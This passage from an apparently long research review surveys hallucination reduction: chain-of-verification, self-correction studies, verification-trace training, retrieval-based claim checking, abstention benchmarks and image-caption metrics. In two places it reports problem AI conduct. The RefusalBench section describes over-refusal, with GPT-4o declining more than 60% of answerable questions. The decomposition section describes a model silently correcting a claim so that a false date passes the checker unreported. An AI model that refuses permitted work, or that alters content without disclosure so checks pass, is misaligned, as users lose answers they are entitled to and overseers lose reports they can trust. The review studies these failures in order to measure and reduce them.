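Hiding the draft helped on both sets. On the Wikidata questions, the two-step version reduced wrong entries by 77% and correct entries by 36%. The paper calls the loss of correct entries relatively small. A reader who wants a useful list might disagree, since the average revised list had only about one entry, and 64% of the remaining entries were still wrong.

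Only about 17% of the entries in the model's drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the verification questions about individual entries correctly. The method works because of this gap. The wrong answers also account for much of the lost content, because a model that gets 30% of birthplaces wrong will contradict many true entries as well as false ones.

The second test used 418 questions whose answers had several parts, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The model had no documents to consult. The factored version raised precision from 0.40 in the drafts to 0.50 in the revised answers, and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46.

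In the third test, the model wrote biographies, and an automatic checker used retrieved text to measure the share of supported facts.

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of the facts each version lost. Factor-and-revise reduced unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The factored version without the explicit comparison kept only about 7.5 supported facts.

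With factor-and-revise, Llama 65B also scored higher than ChatGPT (58.7%) and PerplexityAI (61.6%), which searches for documents. PerplexityAI still did better on very rare facts, which Llama may never have learned.

On the harder lists, the factored version was also more precise with open questions (22%) than with yes-or-no questions (19%). A yes-or-no question repeats the draft's claim, and the model tends to agree with it. For example, ChatGPT gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former Japanese prime minister, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957.

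### Evidence from newer models

Direct repeats of these experiments with newer models are hard to find. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) ran chain-of-verification on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they measured creativity in programming and story writing, so their results don't show whether the models made fewer factual errors. Verification generally made the output more varied. In programming, the largest gain was about 12.5%, for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but verification had little effect on the share of programs that worked and obeyed the constraints.

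*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) reports that adding document retrieval to chain-of-verification improved factual accuracy by 28% on engineering tasks. However, all nine figures in its main results table also appear in the 2023 paper's tables as results of different tests. For example, Joseph gives 55.9 as the factual score of ordinary chain-of-verification, but in the 2023 paper this is the score of Llama 65B with no verification. Unless the overlap is explained, the table cannot count as independent evidence.

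The size of the benefit on current models is therefore uncertain. A better model makes fewer errors in its draft, which leaves less to correct, but it may also answer the verification questions more accurately.

### When a self-check can help

A self-check can improve an answer only if the model does better on the narrow questions than it did in the draft. Suppose 20 of a draft's 100 claims are false, and a checker removes 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 4 false claims and 72 true ones, so the share of false claims falls from 20% to 5.3% (4/76).

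Now suppose that the checker shares many of the drafter's errors and catches only 30% of the false claims, but still removes 10% of the true ones. Then 14 false claims and 72 true ones remain, and the error share is 14/86, or 16.3%. The checker deletes eight true claims to remove six false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

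In general, if e is the error share of the draft, d the share of false claims that the checker removes and f the share of true claims that it removes, then

error share afterwards = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

A self-check that removes claims lowers the share of false claims in an answer only when it removes a larger fraction of the false claims than of the true ones. If 20% of the claims are false and the checker removes 10% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, the answer gets shorter, but 20% of the remaining claims are still false.

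Hiding the draft raises d by preventing the model from copying its own mistakes. It cannot help with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, because the model gives the same wrong answer when asked again. A different model or an outside document is more likely to expose these errors.

### The dispute over self-correction

Chain-of-verification checks separate facts. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about a harder question, whether a model can find mistakes in its own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, given the review. It could repeat the process once.

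Earlier studies reported large gains from this kind of review, but Huang and colleagues traced them to the use of correct answers during the test. The software compared each attempt with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows accuracy with and without the answer key.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, no key | With answer key |
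|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, common sense | 64.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

Using the answer key to identify wrong answers can raise a model's score even if the model only guesses at replacements. CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test, has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, with up to two attempts per question, it would have corrected half of its errors and scored about 88%, compared with its actual score of 89.7%.

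Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues tried several review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy above the first answer's. They used only 200 questions per test for every model except GPT-3.5, so small drops such as GPT-4's two points on common sense could be due to chance. The drops for Llama 2 and for GPT-3.5 on common sense are too large to be due to chance.

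Two further comparisons cast doubt on other reported gains. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the review prompt explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

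These findings are compatible with the chain-of-verification results. Huang and colleagues asked models to judge whole answers that were still visible in the prompt. Chain-of-verification breaks an answer into simple factual questions and can hide the original answer while the model responds to them. A multi-step argument is harder to divide this way because each step depends on the ones before it.

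The main difficulty in self-correction seems to be finding the mistake. According to *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them Given The Error Location* (Tyen, Mansoor et al., 2023), self-correction fails because models cannot locate logical errors, though they can fix an error once someone points it out.

Later papers challenged the negative conclusion, including *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' step-by-step reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often recovered within the same response. Sometimes they noted the error, and sometimes they used the right value without mentioning it.

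### Errors that look like the model's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss their own errors because they lack knowledge or because they do not apply it. It places the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. If the model corrects only the user's error, it evidently had the knowledge to correct its own.

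Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when it must correct its own error rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on a test covering trivial questions, school mathematics and real mistakes from mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

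Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking mode off, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer after its own errors 11.7% of the time, and 86.8% of the time when "Wait" followed them. With thinking mode on, it scored 84.3%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in common fine-tuning datasets contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Two large datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first dataset, the blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of these examples were not about mathematics, but the improvement carried over to mathematical problems.

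For Llama and Qwen, Tsui also computed the average difference in activations between the two conditions. Shifting the activations from "model's error" towards "user's error" made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism. The results suggest that the phrase "from another source" in chain-of-verification's final prompt could matter, though neither study tested this.

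Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had small or even negative blind spots. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of school mathematics problems after an error in its own response and 88.9% after the same error from a user. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for language models in general, because training can make a model notice and fix mistakes while it works.

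The size of this effect on natural errors is less clear. Tsui inserted the errors in his main test, and many were easy to spot. When he took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the errors they missed were probably beyond their knowledge, in which case attributing them to the user would not help.

Factual recall is also harder to self-check than mathematics. A model can repeat a calculation and compare the results, but rereading a birthday it only partly remembers gives it no new evidence. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, was still wrong on more than half of the SimpleQA questions it answered. *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, still called self-correction contested and described it as most effective with reliable external feedback.

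### Training a model to verify its answers

A developer can also build the check into training. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fanar 2.0* for Fanar-27B, an Arabic and English model that the Qatar Computing Research Institute built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The previous version of Fanar used knowledge probing, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, as one variant of R-Tuning does. Fanar 2.0 keeps this method and adds training examples that contain a verification trace, a written record of the model checking an answer.

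Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the right year is 1934. A trace might run as follows:

1. The model gives a first answer, 1931.
2. A verification question approaches the same fact differently, for instance by asking how old the bridge was in 2000. The model answers 66 years.
3. The model answers the original question again with this exchange in view and says 1934.
4. A judgment compares the two answers and finds them inconsistent.
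5. The model abstains. If the answers had agreed, it would have given the answer.

In this example, the second answer is right, but the disagreement shows that the model's knowledge is unreliable.

Training on such examples creates a problem. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token in an example more probable, including the false "1931", so the model could learn the error along with the procedure for catching it. The developers avoid this with stage-level loss masking. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and they calculate it only over the stages that contain no false answer:

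L = −Σ log p(token | question and earlier text), summed over the tokens in unmasked stages

The false answer stays in the model's context, so the model can learn to react to it. But the answer's tokens do not count towards the loss, so training does not directly reward the model for writing "1931". The verification question, the judgment and the decision to abstain still count.

The published benchmarks for Fanar-27B test the finished model, so they don't isolate the effect of this training. Several of the same researchers separately evaluated what appears to be the same method, under the name VeriFY. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions. Each model wrote its own answers for its training traces, while Gemma 3 27B wrote the verification questions and judged consistency.

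The experiments used two kinds of masking. Minimal masking leaves out only the false stages. Span masking leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage, so it also discards some correct text. The table shows right and wrong answers on TriviaQA as percentages of all questions, and the rest are abstentions.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, right / wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, right / wrong | Gemma 3 12B, right / wrong |
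|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 / 22.0 | 79.9 / 14.8 | 76.8 / 23.1 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 / 6.9 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 62.4 / 6.4 |
| Abstain when repeated samples disagree | 74.0 / 11.3 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 72.8 / 13.7 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 / 6.6 | 73.8 / 10.4 | 70.8 / 10.1 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 / 9.7 | 75.0 / 10.1 | 72.0 / 8.8 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 / 10.0 | 75.8 / 9.7 | 70.9 / 7.2 |

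For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY with minimal masking cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by 2.7 points. Knowledge probing left 2.8 points fewer wrong answers than this version of VeriFY, but also 10 points fewer right ones. Knowledge probing would be better only if a wrong answer did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The evidence for masking itself is mixed. Minimal masking gave more right answers than no masking in all eight models, but also more wrong answers in five. Its clearest effect was to make the models abstain less often. If unmasked training mainly taught models false facts, masking should have reduced wrong answers more consistently.

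The gains also shrank on other datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, VeriFY with minimal masking raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were correct from 44.2% to 56.0%. Abstaining when repeated samples disagreed raised it to 55.9% and lost a similar share of the original model's correct answers, but VeriFY does not need repeated samples.

Traces from a different family of models worked poorly. After training on traces from Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B was right on 57.8% of the questions it answered, the same as before training. Developers may therefore need to generate new traces for each family of models.

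The trained model writes its trace as one continuous text, so its first answer is in context when it answers the verification question. In this respect, VeriFY resembles the joint version of chain-of-verification, which was the weakest in the 2023 experiments. The training traces may reduce copying, because the model wrote the verification answers in them without its first answers in context.

Repeated errors remain a problem. For a clear training signal, Altinisik and colleagues kept a trace only if a right first answer passed the consistency check or a wrong one failed it. The models therefore had no examples of how to handle a wrong answer that passes their own check.

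## Checking claims against outside evidence

Outside evidence, such as a web page, company records or a medical guideline, can expose errors that a model's self-check would miss, but only if the system finds the right passage and interprets it correctly.

### A biography, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about an invented engineer: "Clara Venn was born in Bristol in 1921. She designed the Harrow Lane footbridge, which opened in 1958, and won two national prizes." A typical system checks it in five steps:

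1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She designed the Harrow Lane footbridge" becomes "Clara Venn designed the Harrow Lane footbridge".
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim from the web or a fixed set of documents.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
5. Keep, edit or delete the claim, or abstain if too little of the answer remains.

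| Claim | Evidence | Judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Venn was born in Bristol | An obituary gives Bristol | Supported | Keep |
| Clara Venn was born in 1921 | The obituary gives 1921 | Supported | Keep |
| Clara Venn designed the Harrow Lane footbridge | A council record names her | Supported | Keep |
| The Harrow Lane footbridge opened in 1958 | The council record gives 1961 | Contradicted | Change to 1961 |
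| Clara Venn won two national prizes | No mention of prizes | Undecided | Delete, or mark as unconfirmed |

If the search had found nothing about Clara Venn, the system should have declined to give a biography.

### Splitting an answer without changing its meaning

Sentences are often too long to judge as a unit. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split ChatGPT-written biographies into single facts. The average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

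Splitting an answer into claims can also remove words that affect its meaning. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. Each claim the checker extracts must make sense on its own and keep negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may". If "She may have designed the bridge" loses its "may", the system will check a stronger claim than the one the model made.

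Unclear pronouns also make the search less reliable. A query that begins "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" may not find pages about Mount Rainier. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model state the subject of each sentence explicitly as it splits the answer, in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*.

A model that rewords claims may also correct them. Suppose the draft says the footbridge opened in 1958, and the model changes the date to the correct one, 1961, while splitting the draft, without reporting it. The checker then confirms 1961, and the false date stays in the answer. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) traces such changes to instructions that allow the model to make corrections. Under neutral instructions, only 0.2 to 0.5% of claims were affected. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking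 and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids the problem by copying claims word for word, but a copied claim can contain a pronoun such as "She" without showing whom it refers to.

### Searching and editing with RARR

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early system that finds evidence for a finished text and edits the text to match. Google's PaLM model writes questions about every part of the text. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages through Google Search and keeps the most relevant passage. PaLM then checks whether the text and the passage imply the same answer to the question. If they disagree, it edits the text, changing as little as possible.

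In one example, a draft states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes, but an article gives an average of about two hours. The edit changes only the time.

People judged what share of the sentences in each text the retrieved evidence fully supported. An automatic score estimated the same thing with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. The researchers also measured how much of the draft survived:

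preservation = I × max(1 − edit distance / length of draft, 0)

The term I is 1 if the revision fully preserves the draft's intent and 0 otherwise. The edit distance counts single-character changes. Without this measure, a system could get a perfect score by replacing the draft with any document it found.

| Text | Supported sentences, human score | Supported sentences, automatic score | Revisions that preserved intent |
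|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to Google questions | 35.4% → 43.4% | 45.6% → 54.9% | 90.0% |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes-or-no questions | 24.5% → 31.5% | 37.6% → 45.1% | 92.6% |
| Conversational replies by LaMDA, another Google model | 13.2% → 28.3% | 18.8% → 29.4% | 95.6% |

The automatic scores were always higher than the human ones, by up to 14 percentage points. The two were closer on the size of the improvement, so the automatic score is more useful for comparing texts than for measuring how much of a text is supported.

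Even after RARR edited the drafts, people found full support for fewer than half of the sentences, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. An earlier editor, EFEC, raised the human score on the Google questions to 48.3%, but only 16% of its revisions preserved the draft's intent, and it often reduced a passage to one sentence.

### Agreement between automatic and human judgements

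Min and colleagues asked annotators to check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. The annotators found support for 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, the researchers also built automatic checkers that retrieve Wikipedia passages and use a model to judge whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score.

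Retrieval was essential to this accuracy. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's facts without any passages, it accepted 82.1% of them, almost twice the human figure.

A checker can come close to the correct overall score while misjudging individual claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. Random labels came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score and 8.3 points of ChatGPT's because both scores are near 50%. A system that edits answers needs a checker that judges each claim correctly.

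An automatic checker's errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In the biography test by Dhuliawala and colleagues, Llama 65B with chain-of-verification scored almost 10 points higher than PerplexityAI. But the automatic checker scored PerplexityAI lower than human raters did by about the same amount, so the lead may not be real.

SAFE, an automatic checker from 2024, uses Google Search to judge the claims in long answers on many subjects. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. The choice of search tool therefore made little difference, but these correlations do not show that either checker matches human judgments.

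### Deleting, quoting or rewriting

Later systems try to improve both the search and the repair. Yan and colleagues search for each fact directly instead of writing questions about the draft. They combined two automatic scores, one for how much of the answer has support and one for how much of the retrieved evidence is useful. On GPT-3.5's answers to Google questions, their system scored 0.714, compared with 0.534 for their rerun of RARR. Most of this advantage came from better evidence. Before editing, their support score was already 0.665, compared with 0.508 for RARR, and editing raised it only to 0.681.

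Joseph's system uses documents to answer the questions that chain-of-verification generates, retrieves more documents when its confidence is low, and flags claims it still cannot verify. The design is sensible, but its benefit is unknown because of the doubts about its reported scores.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three repairs on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on documents in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector first selected 916 answers as probably faulty. The system split these into 7,926 claims, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether the source supported each one. The system could then delete an unsupported claim, replace it with source text or rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler repair.

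For example, one answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the supported one and produced "She could face 15 years in prison".

Three models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

| Repair | Claims kept | Faulty answers, Qwen | Faulty answers, Llama | Faulty answers, Gemma |
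|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, and the repairs that kept more of the answer also left more hallucinations. The percentages are less reliable because every judge flagged too many of the original answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in only 80.8% of them. Gemma flagged almost everything, which left little room for a repair to show an improvement.

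The system also flagged many supported claims. Of the 2,584 flagged claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, only 1,035 were unsupported. Deleting all the flagged claims would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9%, but it would also remove 27% of the supported ones.

The system flagged a claim when the estimated probability of support was below 0.5. Lowering this cut-off to 0.1 would have helped. The system would have wrongly flagged 451 fewer supported claims, though it would have missed 83 more unsupported ones.

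### False alarms in medical answers

The most detailed audit of such a system comes from cardiology. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer from memory 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any refuted claims, up to three times. The researchers tested four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

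They examined all 606 claims that the checker refuted before any rewriting, and a physician confirmed the genuine hallucinations.

| Finding | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source but missing from the collection | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of a guideline | 37 |

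Fewer than half of the flagged claims were hallucinations. False alarms do harm because the system then rewrites correct claims. The checker still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced.

Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, but this counts only claims that the checker still flagged. To look for missed errors, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From this review, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would mean about 450 errors among 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers, so the share of final answers with an error is probably much higher than 1.7%. The errors the physician found were small but specific, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats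 per minute instead of 170.

A single run of the check caught 36 to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together caught 71 to 80%. Some hallucinations that a run appeared to miss may not have been in its draft, because the runs seem to have started from separate drafts.

A stronger checker also helped somewhat. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims and passages, it confirmed 82% of genuine hallucinations and rejected about half of false alarms. It also disputed 11 of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and the physician found errors in three of those 11. Among 89 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 did not dispute, only two were wrong. Human reviewers could therefore start with the claims on which the checkers disagree.

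### Misleading, outdated and conflicting sources

The wording of a search affects what it finds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a draft states that California produces more peaches than Georgia. A search for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

Narrowing the search can help when the expected location of the answer is known. In the cardiology study, restricting the search to the relevant guideline and section raised the number of distinct hallucinations caught from 42 to 47 out of 59.

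A passage can also be about the right subject without settling the claim. One draft correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page inviting viewers to watch it on MeTV, a rerun channel, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, Mulakkayala and colleagues' system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its "scattered and overwhelming" menu. The new sentence had support in the source but did not address the ambience.

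A correct edit can make an answer contradict itself. After RARR found evidence that Homer Simpson has four fingers on each hand, it corrected the number but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

Sources may also contradict one another. RARR compares the draft with one passage at a time, so a later passage can undo an edit based on an earlier one. A system needs a rule for choosing between conflicting sources, which Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy. For medical guidelines, the rule might favour the newest edition. If no rule resolves the conflict, the system can report both versions with their sources or abstain.

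### When the evidence is missing

Failing to find support for a claim does not show that it is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labelled "not supported". Only 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven looked wrong only when the whole page was considered, often because the page did not mention them. One of these was a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Annotators had mislabelled three others, including one that appeared in a Wikipedia article other than the one about its subject.

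How much silence should count against a claim depends on how likely the source would be to mention it if it were true. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before the search, and m the probability that the search finds support for it if it is true. If searches never find support for false claims, then

P(true | no support found) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p, the probability that a claim is true before the check, is 0.8. An encyclopedia would almost certainly mention a Nobel Prize, so m, the probability that it mentions the claim if the claim is true, might be 0.95. Finding no mention then lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 17%. An encyclopedia would often omit a donation to charity. If m is 0.2 for that claim, the probability falls only to about 76%.

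When a system finds no support for a claim, it should first search again with different wording or in another source. If it still finds none and the answer must stay within a set of documents, it should remove the claim. If the answer is about the world, the system can keep the claim and tell the user that it could not confirm it, or delete the claim if an error would do serious harm. It should not edit the claim as if it had found a contradiction. In the cardiology study, 18 distinct claims were correct but missing from the collection, and the system weakened 11 of them by repeatedly rewriting them until they passed the check.

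### Abstaining when the documents are flawed

Sometimes the retrieved documents cannot answer the question at all. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models notice. They started with questions that leading models could answer from supplied documents, and had language models alter the question or the documents to introduce one of six flaws:

- ambiguity, such as a "bat" that could be an animal or sports equipment;
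- contradiction, such as two different revenue figures;
- missing information, such as an absent name;
- a false premise, such as a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division";
- the wrong level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income with only two salaries to go on;
- a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful.

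Mild versions of each flaw left the question answerable, to test whether the model abstained when it should have answered. In the stronger versions, the model had to decline to answer and give the right reason. The final tests had 1,600 questions with one document and 1,506 with several documents.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one document, correctly declining 73.0% of the questions it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Declining for the wrong reason also counted as a failure, so the models may have declined some of the remaining questions too. Declining for the wrong reason avoids a false answer, but if the model reports missing information when the documents actually conflict, the user may look for more documents instead of deciding which one to trust.

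Models that rarely answered flawed questions tended to decline too many good ones. On the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason longer improved its score by less than one percentage point. Training on preferences between better and worse responses helped more. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained this way scored 3.4 times as high as a version without this training, but the largest OLMo model still scored only 19.3%.

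All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test may also favour the two top scorers, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, because they were among the four models that wrote the altered questions and had to approve each one. Muhamed and colleagues supplied the documents, so the results do not show whether a complete system would detect the flaw and search for better evidence.

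## Abstention and verification for images, video and audio

A photograph usually contains the evidence needed to answer a question about it, whereas a system that checks answers against documents may not find the evidence it needs. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, may still answer wrongly because it misperceives the image or favors what is typical over what the image shows. In such a model, an encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. The most probable next word may name an object that usually appears in similar scenes, even if it is absent from this one.

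*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misperception, in which a model counts four people as three. *R-CoV* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of expectation, in which LLaVA-1.5, an open model, mentioned a backpack in a picture of a skier who had none. When asked to mark the backpack's position, the model marked the skier.

Models seem to rely more on expectation as a description gets longer. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of each token with and without the image. The image made a token about 1.5 times as probable on average in the first half of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, but only about 1.07 times as probable in the second half.

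### CHAIR and POPE

Many studies of image descriptions use CHAIR (Rohrbach et al., 2018), which compares the objects in a caption with those that people have labelled in the image. It has two versions:

object-level CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

caption-level CHAIR = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Suppose two captions mention five objects each, and one includes a dog and a bench that are not in its image. Object-level CHAIR is 2/10, or 20%, and caption-level CHAIR is 1/2, or 50%. The images usually come from COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. CHAIR therefore misses invented objects of any other kind, as well as wrong colours, numbers and positions.

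POPE (Li et al., 2023) tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The right answer is yes for half of the questions. The other half name absent objects, drawn at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The last group, called adversarial, is usually the hardest because the other objects in the image make the absent one seem likely.

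A model that answers yes to every POPE question has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score of 66.7%, so F1 alone can make it look much better than guessing. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the early open model mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 52.6% and an F1 score of 67.7%, so it must have answered yes to almost every question.

### Why shorter captions score better

A model can lower its caption-level CHAIR score by naming fewer objects. Suppose each object in a caption has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A caption with ten objects then has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while a caption with five has a 23% chance. The score falls by almost half, even though the model is no better at perceiving images.

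Object-level CHAIR would stay at 5% in this example, but in practice it often falls too, because errors are more common late in a caption. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), both versions of CHAIR kept rising for most methods as the limit on caption length increased. The F1 score, which also rewards naming objects that are present, levelled off after 128 tokens. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports about ten times as much hallucination in long captions as in short ones for InstructBLIP.

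Some methods reported to reduce hallucination also shorten captions considerably. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. When every caption was limited to 64 tokens, the method still reduced caption-level CHAIR from 28.0% to 21.5%. However, its captions were still shorter than the original model's, so this comparison does not fully remove the effect of length.

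*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer case of a misleading improvement. A rival method, VTI, lowered caption-level CHAIR from the unmodified model's 53% to 36%, but its captions were 18% shorter and its object-level CHAIR was no better.

Researchers have tried to correct for length by dividing errors by the amount of text. Zhao and colleagues did this for a method that penalizes tokens whose probability depends little on the image. On LLaVA-1.5, the method's caption-level CHAIR divided by average caption length was 0.60%, compared with 0.62% for ordinary decoding with the same search procedure, and it produced 16.0 hallucinated tokens per 100, compared with 16.2. On Shikra, its length-adjusted CHAIR was 0.74%, worse than the 0.59% and 0.60% of two rival methods.

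The same method looked far better on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about images. A GPT model rated the method's answers 3.55 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.69 for the best rival. Zhao and colleagues warn that these ratings may be biased towards their method's cautious style, and the small difference in length-adjusted CHAIR supports this.

Dividing caption-level CHAIR by caption length can make shorter captions look worse even when the error rate is the same. In the example with a 5% error rate, the result is 4.0% per object for captions with ten objects and 4.5% for captions with five.

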